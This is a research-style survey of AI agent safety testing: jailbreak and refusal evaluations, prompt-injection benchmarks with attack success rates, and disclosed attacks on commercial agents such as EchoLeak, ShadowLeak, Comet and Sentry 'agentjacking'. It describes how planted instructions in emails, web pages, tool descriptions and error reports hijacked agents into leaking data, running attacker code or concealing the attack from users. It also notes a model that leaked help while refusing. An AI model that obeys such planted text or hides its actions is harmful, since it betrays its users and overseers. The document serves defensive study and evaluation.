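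OpenAI's agent tests used conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, including some in which the model could act through services connected to the chat. Graders judged the model's actions as well as its final answer. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions, for example when a user wanted help with fraud or planning a violent attack. It also refused fewer harmless requests in OpenAI's broader safety tests, so the gain in safety did not come from a general tendency to refuse. OpenAI built these tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

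OpenAI tested jailbreaks in two ways, both without the filters that protect the product. The static test used prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused at high rates, and more often than its predecessors. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this difference arose because the prompts targeted the older models' weaknesses. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose output was not used to train GPT-6 Astra, so it could not have done well on those merely by learning that attacker's patterns.

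In the adaptive test, an attacking system held a conversation with the model, read its replies and changed its approach. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a given number of attacks. This standard is strict, but it suits the threat because a determined user needs to succeed only once. GPT-6 Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite unlike those used in its training. Compared with the static result, this is better evidence that the improvement would carry over to new jailbreaks, though only to ones that such attackers can find.

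### False authorisation and divided projects

Many requests are permitted only because someone has agreed to them. Testing a website for vulnerabilities, for example, is legitimate if the owner has consented and may be a crime otherwise. Test designers decide whether each request counts as permitted, but an agent usually has only the user's word that anyone has consented.

Mythos 5.1 refused more of the forbidden coding requests than Opus 5 did, but in a separate automated audit, Anthropic found that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily. A model can therefore refuse more plain requests and still be more lenient with users who lie about being authorised, which the refusal rate would not measure.

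Training a model to reject every unverifiable claim would shut out honest security staff, who can't prove their authority in a chat either. Checking users outside the conversation makes more sense. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. Neither measure helps if an approved user is dishonest or a thief takes over the account.

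A user can also hide a harmful purpose by dividing a project into tasks that look innocent. Code that records a phone's location could be part of an app for finding lost phones or a tool for stalking someone. If the user asks for the code in one session and for help installing it in another, neither request has to mention the victim. Tool calls present the same difficulty when each is within an agent's permissions but together they serve an unauthorised purpose. Each of Anthropic's 61 forbidden coding requests breaks the company's rules on its own, so a model could refuse all of them and still help with a divided project.

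OpenAI has a test that comes closer to this problem, though it covers conversations about self-harm and violence rather than work by agents. The user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than its predecessors. OpenAI also tested the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, but this would still miss a user who spread the work across different companies' models.

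A model can give some help even while refusing. In one of Anthropic's tests on elections, also a conversation and not an agent task, a user asked several times for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time, but in its refusals it described how to build such a list, which Anthropic noted could reduce the work of making one. A test that recorded only whether the model produced the list would have missed this help.

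These gaps matter because people also try to misuse agents outside tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Safeguards that the tests switch off

Fable 5.1 is used with separate classifiers, programs that sort requests and responses by risk and can block an exchange about cybersecurity or biology. After a block, the product sometimes passes the request to a fallback model, usually an older one. For Fable 5.1 this is often Claude Opus 4.8, which may answer or refuse.

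Anthropic's refusal tests for coding and computer use leave out these safeguards. The published refusal rates therefore probably understate how often the finished product would stop a harmful request, and probably overstate how often it would help with a permitted one, because classifiers sometimes block permitted requests by mistake. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless uses, although fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. There can be many such errors. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology.

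Testing the model alone is still worthwhile, because classifiers can hide a weakness in it. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026, and one set of requests was for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early variant rarely refused these requests when the classifiers were switched off, although the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had not shown this weakness. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The configurations with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness.

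## Tests of agents that read hidden instructions from outsiders

In a hijacking test, the tester plays an honest user who asks for something ordinary, and hides an outsider's instructions in material the agent has to read to do the job. The test needs a harmless task, a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, a harmful action the outsider wants, and a check on whether the agent took that action.

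In a test of an email assistant, the task could be to summarise the morning's mail. An outsider's instruction to forward a login code to their address could be hidden in the body of a message from an unknown sender. Afterwards, a program searches the record of tool calls for a message to that address.

### AgentDojo and the experiment of January 2025

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, is the classic test of this kind. It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank), each with its own tools. The attacker's goals, called "injection tasks", are defined separately from the user's requests, so a tester can add a new goal or a new attack without rebuilding the environment.

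For an experiment published in January 2025, CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added more serious injection tasks, such as running an attacker's program on the user's computer. It tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed their new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Both measurements used the same model, so the earlier 11% reflected the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the model.

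The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, although the team had written them for the office environment. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the setting where an agent works.

The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five injection tasks, but the rate varied a lot with the attacker's goal. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often, while getting it to steal files in bulk worked much less often. The script is the more worrying result because it is likely to succeed and can lead to further attacks on the computer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long obsolete, so the 81% figure is not an estimate for current agents.

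### Two public competitions

Public competitions offer prizes to get hundreds of people to attack agents, because a few specialists can think of only so many attacks. In one competition in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About one attempt in 30 succeeded, for a total of more than 60,000 policy violations, in which an agent broke a rule it was supposed to follow. An attack could count as a success even if the agent's reply revealed it.

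*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which added a requirement that the attack stay hidden from the user. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, hosted it for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. The company worked with the British and American government institutes and with several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

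In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used specialised tools, for instance in online shopping, healthcare or finance. In another 15 it worked on software, and in the other eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A participant chose a scenario and a model, wrote the text for the attacker's slot, and watched what the agent did. The website hid the models' names behind random aliases, so participants could not target a company they disliked or avoid a model with a strong reputation.

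The harmful action was always close to the agent's real work. An agent fixing a bug, for example, might be told to insert a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in later. Because the action doesn't look out of place, the test is harder for the model than one in which an agent summarising a recipe is told to transfer money.

The published success rates are unusual because Dziemian and colleagues divide confirmed successes by all attempts, including rough drafts that participants abandoned. Participants could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. About 13% of submissions succeeded. The lower published rates are useful for comparing models under the same rules, but they don't measure the chance that a finished attack will work.

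### Attacks the user cannot see

The concealment requirement reflects how most people use agents, reading the final answer and skipping the long log of tool calls behind it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and one of the messages is an attack disguised as marketing. To succeed, the attacker has to make the assistant mark an important message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which would cause the user to miss the deadline.

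In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. One was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The other scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included hiding the attack, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the judge of the reply. Gray Swan kept the threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it for this one. A different threshold would have given somewhat different success rates.

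The requirement excluded many attacks in which the agent took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, had a published rate of 0.5%. Its reply passed in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts.

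The figure that matters depends on the harm. If the assistant mentions that it wrongly marked an email as read, the user can still open the email, but if it mentions that it sent the user's files to a stranger, the user can't undo the theft. The published rates therefore probably understate the danger of theft.

### What the attackers knew

Participants knew far more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack, see which tools the agent had already used, and knew the exact tool call they had to make it produce. Someone attacking a stranger's email assistant would have to guess most of this. For example, to get the assistant to mark a particular message as read, the attacker might need the message's internal ID.

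Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker cannot respond to what the agent does. This seems right about what attackers know but too strong about how skilled they are. An upper bound would require the participants to have found the best attacks, but OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, run on an internal copy of the Arena, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The participants could also write in only one place and send only one message, while a real attacker could send several emails over a month.

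The government experiment also gives some reason to think that not knowing the target environment is less of an obstacle for attackers than it seems, since attacks written for one environment worked in three others. But those attackers still knew what tools and tasks such environments contained. None of these tests measured how much the success rate falls when the attacker has to guess.

### Differences between agents and models

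Attacks succeeded most often against agents using specialised tools:

| Kind of agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Some models did not follow this order. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). A company whose agent clicks through web pages would therefore learn little from the average for tool use.

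Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios began with material from real coding sessions, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training. If so, the advantage might disappear in an unfamiliar programming environment. This explanation is a guess, and the difference could also reflect where participants chose to spend their effort.

Every model failed against at least some attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (Gray Swan left out four from a preliminary round), and Opus 4.5 failed in 13. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of successful methods by the end.

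More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least that strong would still appear about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

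Within a model family, the more capable model tended to resist attacks better. Among Anthropic's models, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability, but enough to show that a capable model isn't necessarily secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that people choosing a model for an agent should compare the models' security directly.

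The comparison could be distorted if attackers put more effort into some models than others. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and they could switch models whenever they liked. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. Uneven effort alone cannot explain the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, but it might explain the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

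### Attacks that transfer in one direction

After the competition, Gray Swan took a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against all the models. The sample included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of these worked against each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, none worked against Opus 4.5 and 1% worked against Sonnet 4.5.

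Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits something basic about how language models follow instructions, while simple tricks work only on weaker models because stronger ones have learned to ignore them. A simpler possible explanation is that participants had to write better attacks to beat Opus 4.5, and better attacks work on more models. Participants also reused what had worked elsewhere, which may have exaggerated the transfer, and 44 attacks is a small sample.

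Whatever the cause, a company running a weaker model is exposed to attacks written for other models. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected on weak ones will almost always get a reassuring result.

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues see this as a reason to add protections outside the model instead of relying on training alone. The results of these competitions also depend heavily on who enters, since several models might have looked safer than they were if this person had not taken part.

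Gray Swan kept most of the attacks private. It published 95 that had worked on Qwen3 VL but not on any proprietary model. It gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and shared the full set with the two government institutes.

### Scores on later models

Gray Swan has since run more competitions and used the attacks as a benchmark, a standard test for new models. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, drawn from competitions in the first half of 2026. OpenAI used a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies report the chance that at least one attack works in a given number of attempts at a scenario:

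| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53% at fifteen attempts. The scores are from September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

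Models have made real progress, with OpenAI cutting its failure rate by more than two-thirds from one model to the next and Fable 5.1 failing only five times in 7,124 runs. But these rates are for attacks that people wrote against other models. Anthropic leaves out any model that participants attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it and would make the comparison less fair.

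Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked and that transferred well between models. These are much stronger than a typical amateur's attempt, which raises the attack success rates. But nobody had adapted them to the model being tested, which lowers the rates, and the January 2025 experiment showed how large that effect can be. In Anthropic's own coding tests, an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and its fallback model.

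Developers might also have learned from the competitions. Gray Swan gave them attacks on their own models to help them improve, and a model trained on these or similar attacks would have an advantage on a benchmark made from the same contests. The model would still be more secure, but against a narrower range of attacks than readers might assume from its score.

The benchmark also changes between editions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives scores from the July edition, published with Opus 5, in which Opus 5 scored 2.0% and Fable 5 scored 2.8% at fifteen attempts. By September they scored 4.8% and 6.5%. In between, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report and had started testing with the fallbacks that customers encounter. On the September edition, Fable 5.1's rate was almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing Fable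 5.1's September score with Opus 5's July score would suggest that the rate had only halved.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their usual blocking classifiers, which sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, but without any protection specific to prompt injection. OpenAI submitted a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran as the public would use them, which may or may not include extra safeguards. Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst.

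The fallbacks don't seem to explain Fable 5.1's low failure rate. The older model failed once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 itself failed four times in 5,471, which is nearly the same rate.

The tests also differ in their use of extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before acting. Most models in the Arena ran without it, while all the models in Anthropic's comparison used it. When Gray Swan reran the Arena's attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. So some of the apparent progress since Opus 4.5 may come from the difference in reasoning settings.

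Given all this, the difference between GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% is not meaningful, but the difference between 1.0% and 27% is far too large to come from the test conditions. A company choosing a model could reasonably take that larger difference into account.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

The scores for ten and fifteen attempts contain more information than they seem to. If Opus 5 fails with probability 0.4% on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen succeeds is

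1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

The reported figure is 4.8%, probably because successes cluster. If a few scenarios are weak and the rest are solid, many of the extra attempts either repeat a success in a weak scenario or fail again in a solid one, so the overall chance grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

The reported success rates are 0.4% for one attempt, 3.6% for ten and 4.8% for fifteen. If attacks succeeded in about 3% of attempts in each of five of the 37 scenarios and never in the other 32, the average rates would be 0.4%, 3.5% and 4.9%. Many other patterns would also fit, so this doesn't establish that exactly five scenarios are weak.

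Rounding matters with numbers this small. A reported 0.4% could be as low as 0.35%, for which the formula gives 5.1%, only a little above the reported figure. The same comparison is more convincing for other models:

| Test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
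| An earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Current benchmark, Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Current benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Current benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show the clustering most clearly. The model resisted all hundred attempts in more than a third of cases, whereas a hundred independent attempts would almost guarantee a success. CAISI's average similarly stopped at 80% after 25 attempts, so at least one of its five tasks must have stayed difficult despite repeated attempts.

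For Fable 5.1, the table uses the unrounded rate of five failures in 7,124 runs because the rounded 0.1% would predict 1.5% after fifteen attempts and falsely suggest a gap. With only five failures, the overall rate can't show whether they cluster, but the breakdown by setting can. At fifteen attempts, the attack success rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

Clustering helps developers because they can concentrate on a few weak scenarios. A user's risk depends on what the agent does. It may be much lower than the average suggests if the agent only reads email through a dedicated tool, or several times higher if the agent operates a screen.

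### One email to a thousand inboxes

An attacker can target many people instead of trying repeatedly against one. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes at practically no extra cost. If each recipient's agent has a 0.1% chance of following the planted instruction, the attacker can expect one success. If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.4%, the attacker would expect four successes and almost certainly get at least one.

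A provider whose agents read millions of messages from strangers would have to plan for some successful attacks even if the success rate seems negligible, though a person who uses an agent once a day might never encounter one.

This calculation is not a forecast, and its weakest part is the assumption that each recipient's outcome is independent of the others. The 0.1% is an average over many different attacks, but all thousand recipients get the same one. Suppose that one attack in 500 works half the time and the other 499 never work. The average is still 0.1%. If an attacker picks one of the 500 at random and sends it to a thousand people, the expected number of victims is still one, but the attacker will usually hijack no agents and has a 1 in 500 chance of hijacking about 500.

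Real attacks do seem to be uneven in this way. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, even though the vast majority of all attempts on those models had failed. A competent attacker would rehearse on the same model and send only the attack that works.

Other things would make the number smaller. The thousand recipients would use different agents, and many would use none. A spam filter might stop the email before any agent saw it, and some products add protections that the benchmark leaves out. The attacker also couldn't see the conversation and the tools, as the Arena participants could. Most importantly, an assistant that reads email is a tool-using agent, and in that setting the reported success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even after fifteen attempts. The model's 0.1% rate comes almost entirely from agents that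 operate a screen, so it is a poor basis for estimating the risk to a thousand email assistants.

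## Demonstrations against products in use

The tests described so far mostly used simulated inboxes, shops and code projects. Security researchers also attack commercial products, usually through their own accounts, and most tell the vendor before publishing. Their demonstrations show that an attack worked on one version of a product, but not that criminals used it.

Seven disclosures from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the kinds of access that people now give to agents:

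| Product | What the attacker could reach | Where the attack came from | What the user had to do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Work email and files | An email | Ask Copilot a question | Fixed in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | A Gmail inbox | An email | Ask for research on the inbox | Fixed by early August 2025 |
| Comet browser | Accounts open in the browser | A web page | Ask for a summary of the page | Fixed in 2025, according to the vendor |
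| Agents connected to WhatsApp | Message history | The description of another tool | Install that tool | No single vendor responsible |
| Coding agents connected to Sentry | The developer's computer and credentials | An error report | Ask the agent to fix errors | Partial filter in June 2026 |
| Claude for Chrome | Gmail, the latest Google Doc, the calendar | Another browser extension | Install that extension and, by default, approve the task | No patch by 14 July 2026 |
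| ChatGPT Workspace Agents (AgentForger) | Connected work accounts | A link | Click once | Fixed on 8 June 2026 |

Most of the groups behind these demonstrations sell security products, and the one that attacked Comet was building a competitor, so they had reasons to make their findings sound serious. The vendors of the products they attacked have reasons to play the findings down. The most reliable facts are those that both sides accept or that somebody else has checked.

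### Work email and files

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files its user can open. In January 2025 the company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could get internal information out of Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study named after the flaw, explains that the employee never had to open the email. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Researchers call this a zero-click attack, although the victim has to use the assistant.

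The user's app automatically loaded part of Copilot's answer from the internet, and that request carried the information out. This provided the outside communication that Willison's lethal trifecta requires, even though Copilot had no way to send email. Aim got past Microsoft's detector for planted instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of permitted sites.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production system. The product was in use, but the only known attackers were researchers, and Reddy and Gujral credit the private report with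 preventing harm. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options would make an organisation safer, but its assistant would miss some relevant mail.

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed about how serious the flaw was, scoring it 9.3 and 7.5 respectively on the standard ten-point scale (GCVE, 2025). Both accepted that the attacker needed no login and could obtain highly confidential data. They disagreed mainly about whether the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component into other parts of the system. Microsoft thought it did, and this difference accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the scores. The question is hard to settle for an assistant designed to access other programs' data, so small differences between the scores of agent flaws probably mean little.

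ShadowLeak was a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that investigates a question and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. Researchers at the security company Radware sent themselves an email with hidden instructions, and the agent searched the inbox for names and addresses and sent them to a web address Radware controlled. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. SecurityWeek reported that Radware confirmed the attack no longer worked but thought other weaknesses remained. Radware argued that the same approach would work on other services the agent could connect to, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub, but had demonstrated it only on Gmail.

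OpenAI describes what appears to be the same attack and says it worked 50% of the time in testing, while *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives Radware's own result as 100%. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's is for one user request, on a subject close to the planted email's, and Radware may have used other requests or another version of the agent. Neither figure predicts how often the attack would have worked on users who asked for something else.

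*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants, argues that an attacker can exploit them by sending emails or calendar invitations, without inside access, expensive equipment or expertise in machine learning. The researchers shared their findings with Google.

### Browsers that act for their users

Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading what the user has open on another. This rule doesn't restrict an agent built into the browser in the same way, because the agent acts for the user on every site where the user has signed in.

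In July 2025 researchers at Brave, which also makes a browser, reported that hidden text on a web page could take control of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The user only had to ask Comet to summarise the page. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* describes a video in which the attacker took over the user's Perplexity account by obtaining an email address and a one-time login code. Brave also described ways to reach Gmail or banking data, according to Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet that risked sensitive user data*.

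In *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave's own account, Chaikin and Sahib disclose that Brave is developing an agent to do the same kind of work. The rivalry matters little here because Perplexity accepted the finding. According to SQ Magazine, Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, said that the company had worked with Brave on the repair and that the vulnerability was fixed.

Sources disagree about the timing. According to Thurrott, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Digital Watch dates the report to 11 August and says that Brave considered the flaw unfixed when it published on 20 August. Digital Watch probably confused the report with a later warning, since Thurrott says Brave told Perplexity on 11 August that it would go public. It is less clear whether the fix was complete by 20 August.

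Other browsers besides Comet had this problem. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on the Brave team's work, mentions several later disclosures and says that OpenAI adopted some of the team's recommendations in Atlas. Fortune (2025) reports that after Atlas came out in October 2025, several researchers still manipulated its agent with words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link.

The company Manifold Security found a way to start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, without planted text. Another extension could do so by simulating the user's click, provided that it could run scripts on Anthropic's claude.ai website. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked Anthropic's extension and confirmed this. The attacker could choose only from nine tasks that Anthropic had written, but three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. The user had to approve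 the task unless they had switched on "Act without asking".

Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* describes an attack in which a rogue extension has Claude send emails or change documents. A narrower account, in which outside callers can trigger only nine tasks, is better supported. Anthropic set that limit in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, and The Hacker News found the limit in the current code.

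Manifold classified the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but Hardy's confused deputy seems a better description because the extension mistakes the attacker's click for the user's. The attacker writes no instructions that the model could refuse. The Hacker News reports that the attack worked equally well with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models. A company could therefore choose the model with the best score on Gray Swan's benchmark and still be exposed to the attack.

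Manifold reported this flaw and a second, related one on 21 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both. It said it was already tracking the cause of the first under ClaudeBleed, which remained "open pending a complete fix". It did not treat the second as a flaw that needed fixing, because only the extension could trigger it, and only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. There was still no patch on 14 July. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) says the extension became generally available in August with built-in defences against prompt injection. Such defences would not by themselves stop a simulated click.

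*ThisBash Escape*, published by Weizman in November 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to an agent on the user's computer. A malicious browser extension that controlled claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on another one signed in to the same Claude account, so an extension on someone's home browser could reach their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman, whose company sells security products, argues that other Claude features share the design behind the flaw.

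### Tools and error reports

When an agent uses tools from different suppliers, one tool can interfere with another. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to a malicious tool disguised as a source of trivia. The malicious tool's description misled the agent about how to use the WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's phone number.

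The user had to install the malicious tool but did not have to approve any further use of it, because the agent sent the messages with the WhatsApp tool that the user already trusted. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) concludes that approval prompts were irrelevant to the attack, which may be a slight overstatement. A prompt showing the full message and the recipient's number would have given the user a chance to notice the attack, although many people would have approved the message without reading it.

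It is hard to say who should have fixed this, because the WhatsApp tool did what the agent asked, and the agent followed a tool description, as agents must. The maker of the harness could at least warn users when a tool's description changes after they have approved it, or when it refers to another tool.

Coding agents read material that outsiders can write, including reports of software errors. Developers use a service called Sentry to collect these reports from their websites and apps, and an outsider can submit a false one. In June 2026 Tenet Security showed that when a developer asked coding agents to fix recent errors, they would follow instructions planted in a false report. The attacker's code then ran with all the developer's privileges. An attacker could use this method to steal private source code and credentials for the systems that build and release software, among other things,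 according to Muncaster (2026) in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

Tenet said it had confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. This was far higher than the Arena's rate for coding agents, partly because Tenet was testing a finished attack. The task also made the attack easier, because a developer who asks an agent to fix errors wants it to act on what it finds in the reports, so an instruction to run a command looks like part of the job. The agents Tenet tested ran the code even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data.

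Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed, meaning that an outsider could submit a false report to them. The number whose developers let an agent read the reports and run commands must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Forkast, a news site, reports that Sentry learned of the problem on 3 June and by 12 June had begun to filter out one specific piece of text. Sentry declined to make a deeper change, which it called "technically not defensible". Its case is reasonable, because error reports contain whatever text a failing program produced, and no filter can reliably identify which parts an agent might obey. But a filter for one known text does little against an attacker who writes a different one. It seems better to fix the problem in the harness, which could, for example, ask the developer before running any command after the agent has read an outside report. However, a developer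 who sees many such questions may stop reading them.

### An agent created in the victim's name

Zenity Labs, a security company, found a way to create a new agent, whereas the attacks described above misused one that the victim had set up. OpenAI's Workspace Agents lets employees build agents that work through their company accounts. Zenity made a ChatGPT link that built and started an agent designed by the attacker as soon as an employee clicked it. The employee had to be logged in and to have connected at least one service, such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive.

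The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the agent in Zenity's demonstration found a database password, a file of staff pay and a board presentation that mentioned planned layoffs. It also wrote to colleagues in the employee's name and directed them to a false login page. One click therefore let the attacker pursue two possible goals, stealing from the user and deceiving third parties, and the agent kept following the attacker's instructions afterwards.

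Workspace Agents normally ask for approval before sensitive actions, but the attacker's link could turn those approvals off. An approval step offers little protection if the text that needs checking can also change the approval settings. A safer design would let only the user change those settings, on a separate screen.

OpenAI confirmed Zenity's report within a day and fixed the flaw within four, by removing the part of the link that allowed the attack. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says there was no evidence of abuse. Microsoft had taken about four months to repair EchoLeak. OpenAI may have been faster partly because it could remove a convenience, while Copilot still had to read outside email to be useful. But Manifold thought a single line of code would stop the simulated clicks in Claude for Chrome, and that flaw was still open after seven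 weeks.

### False facts that stay in memory

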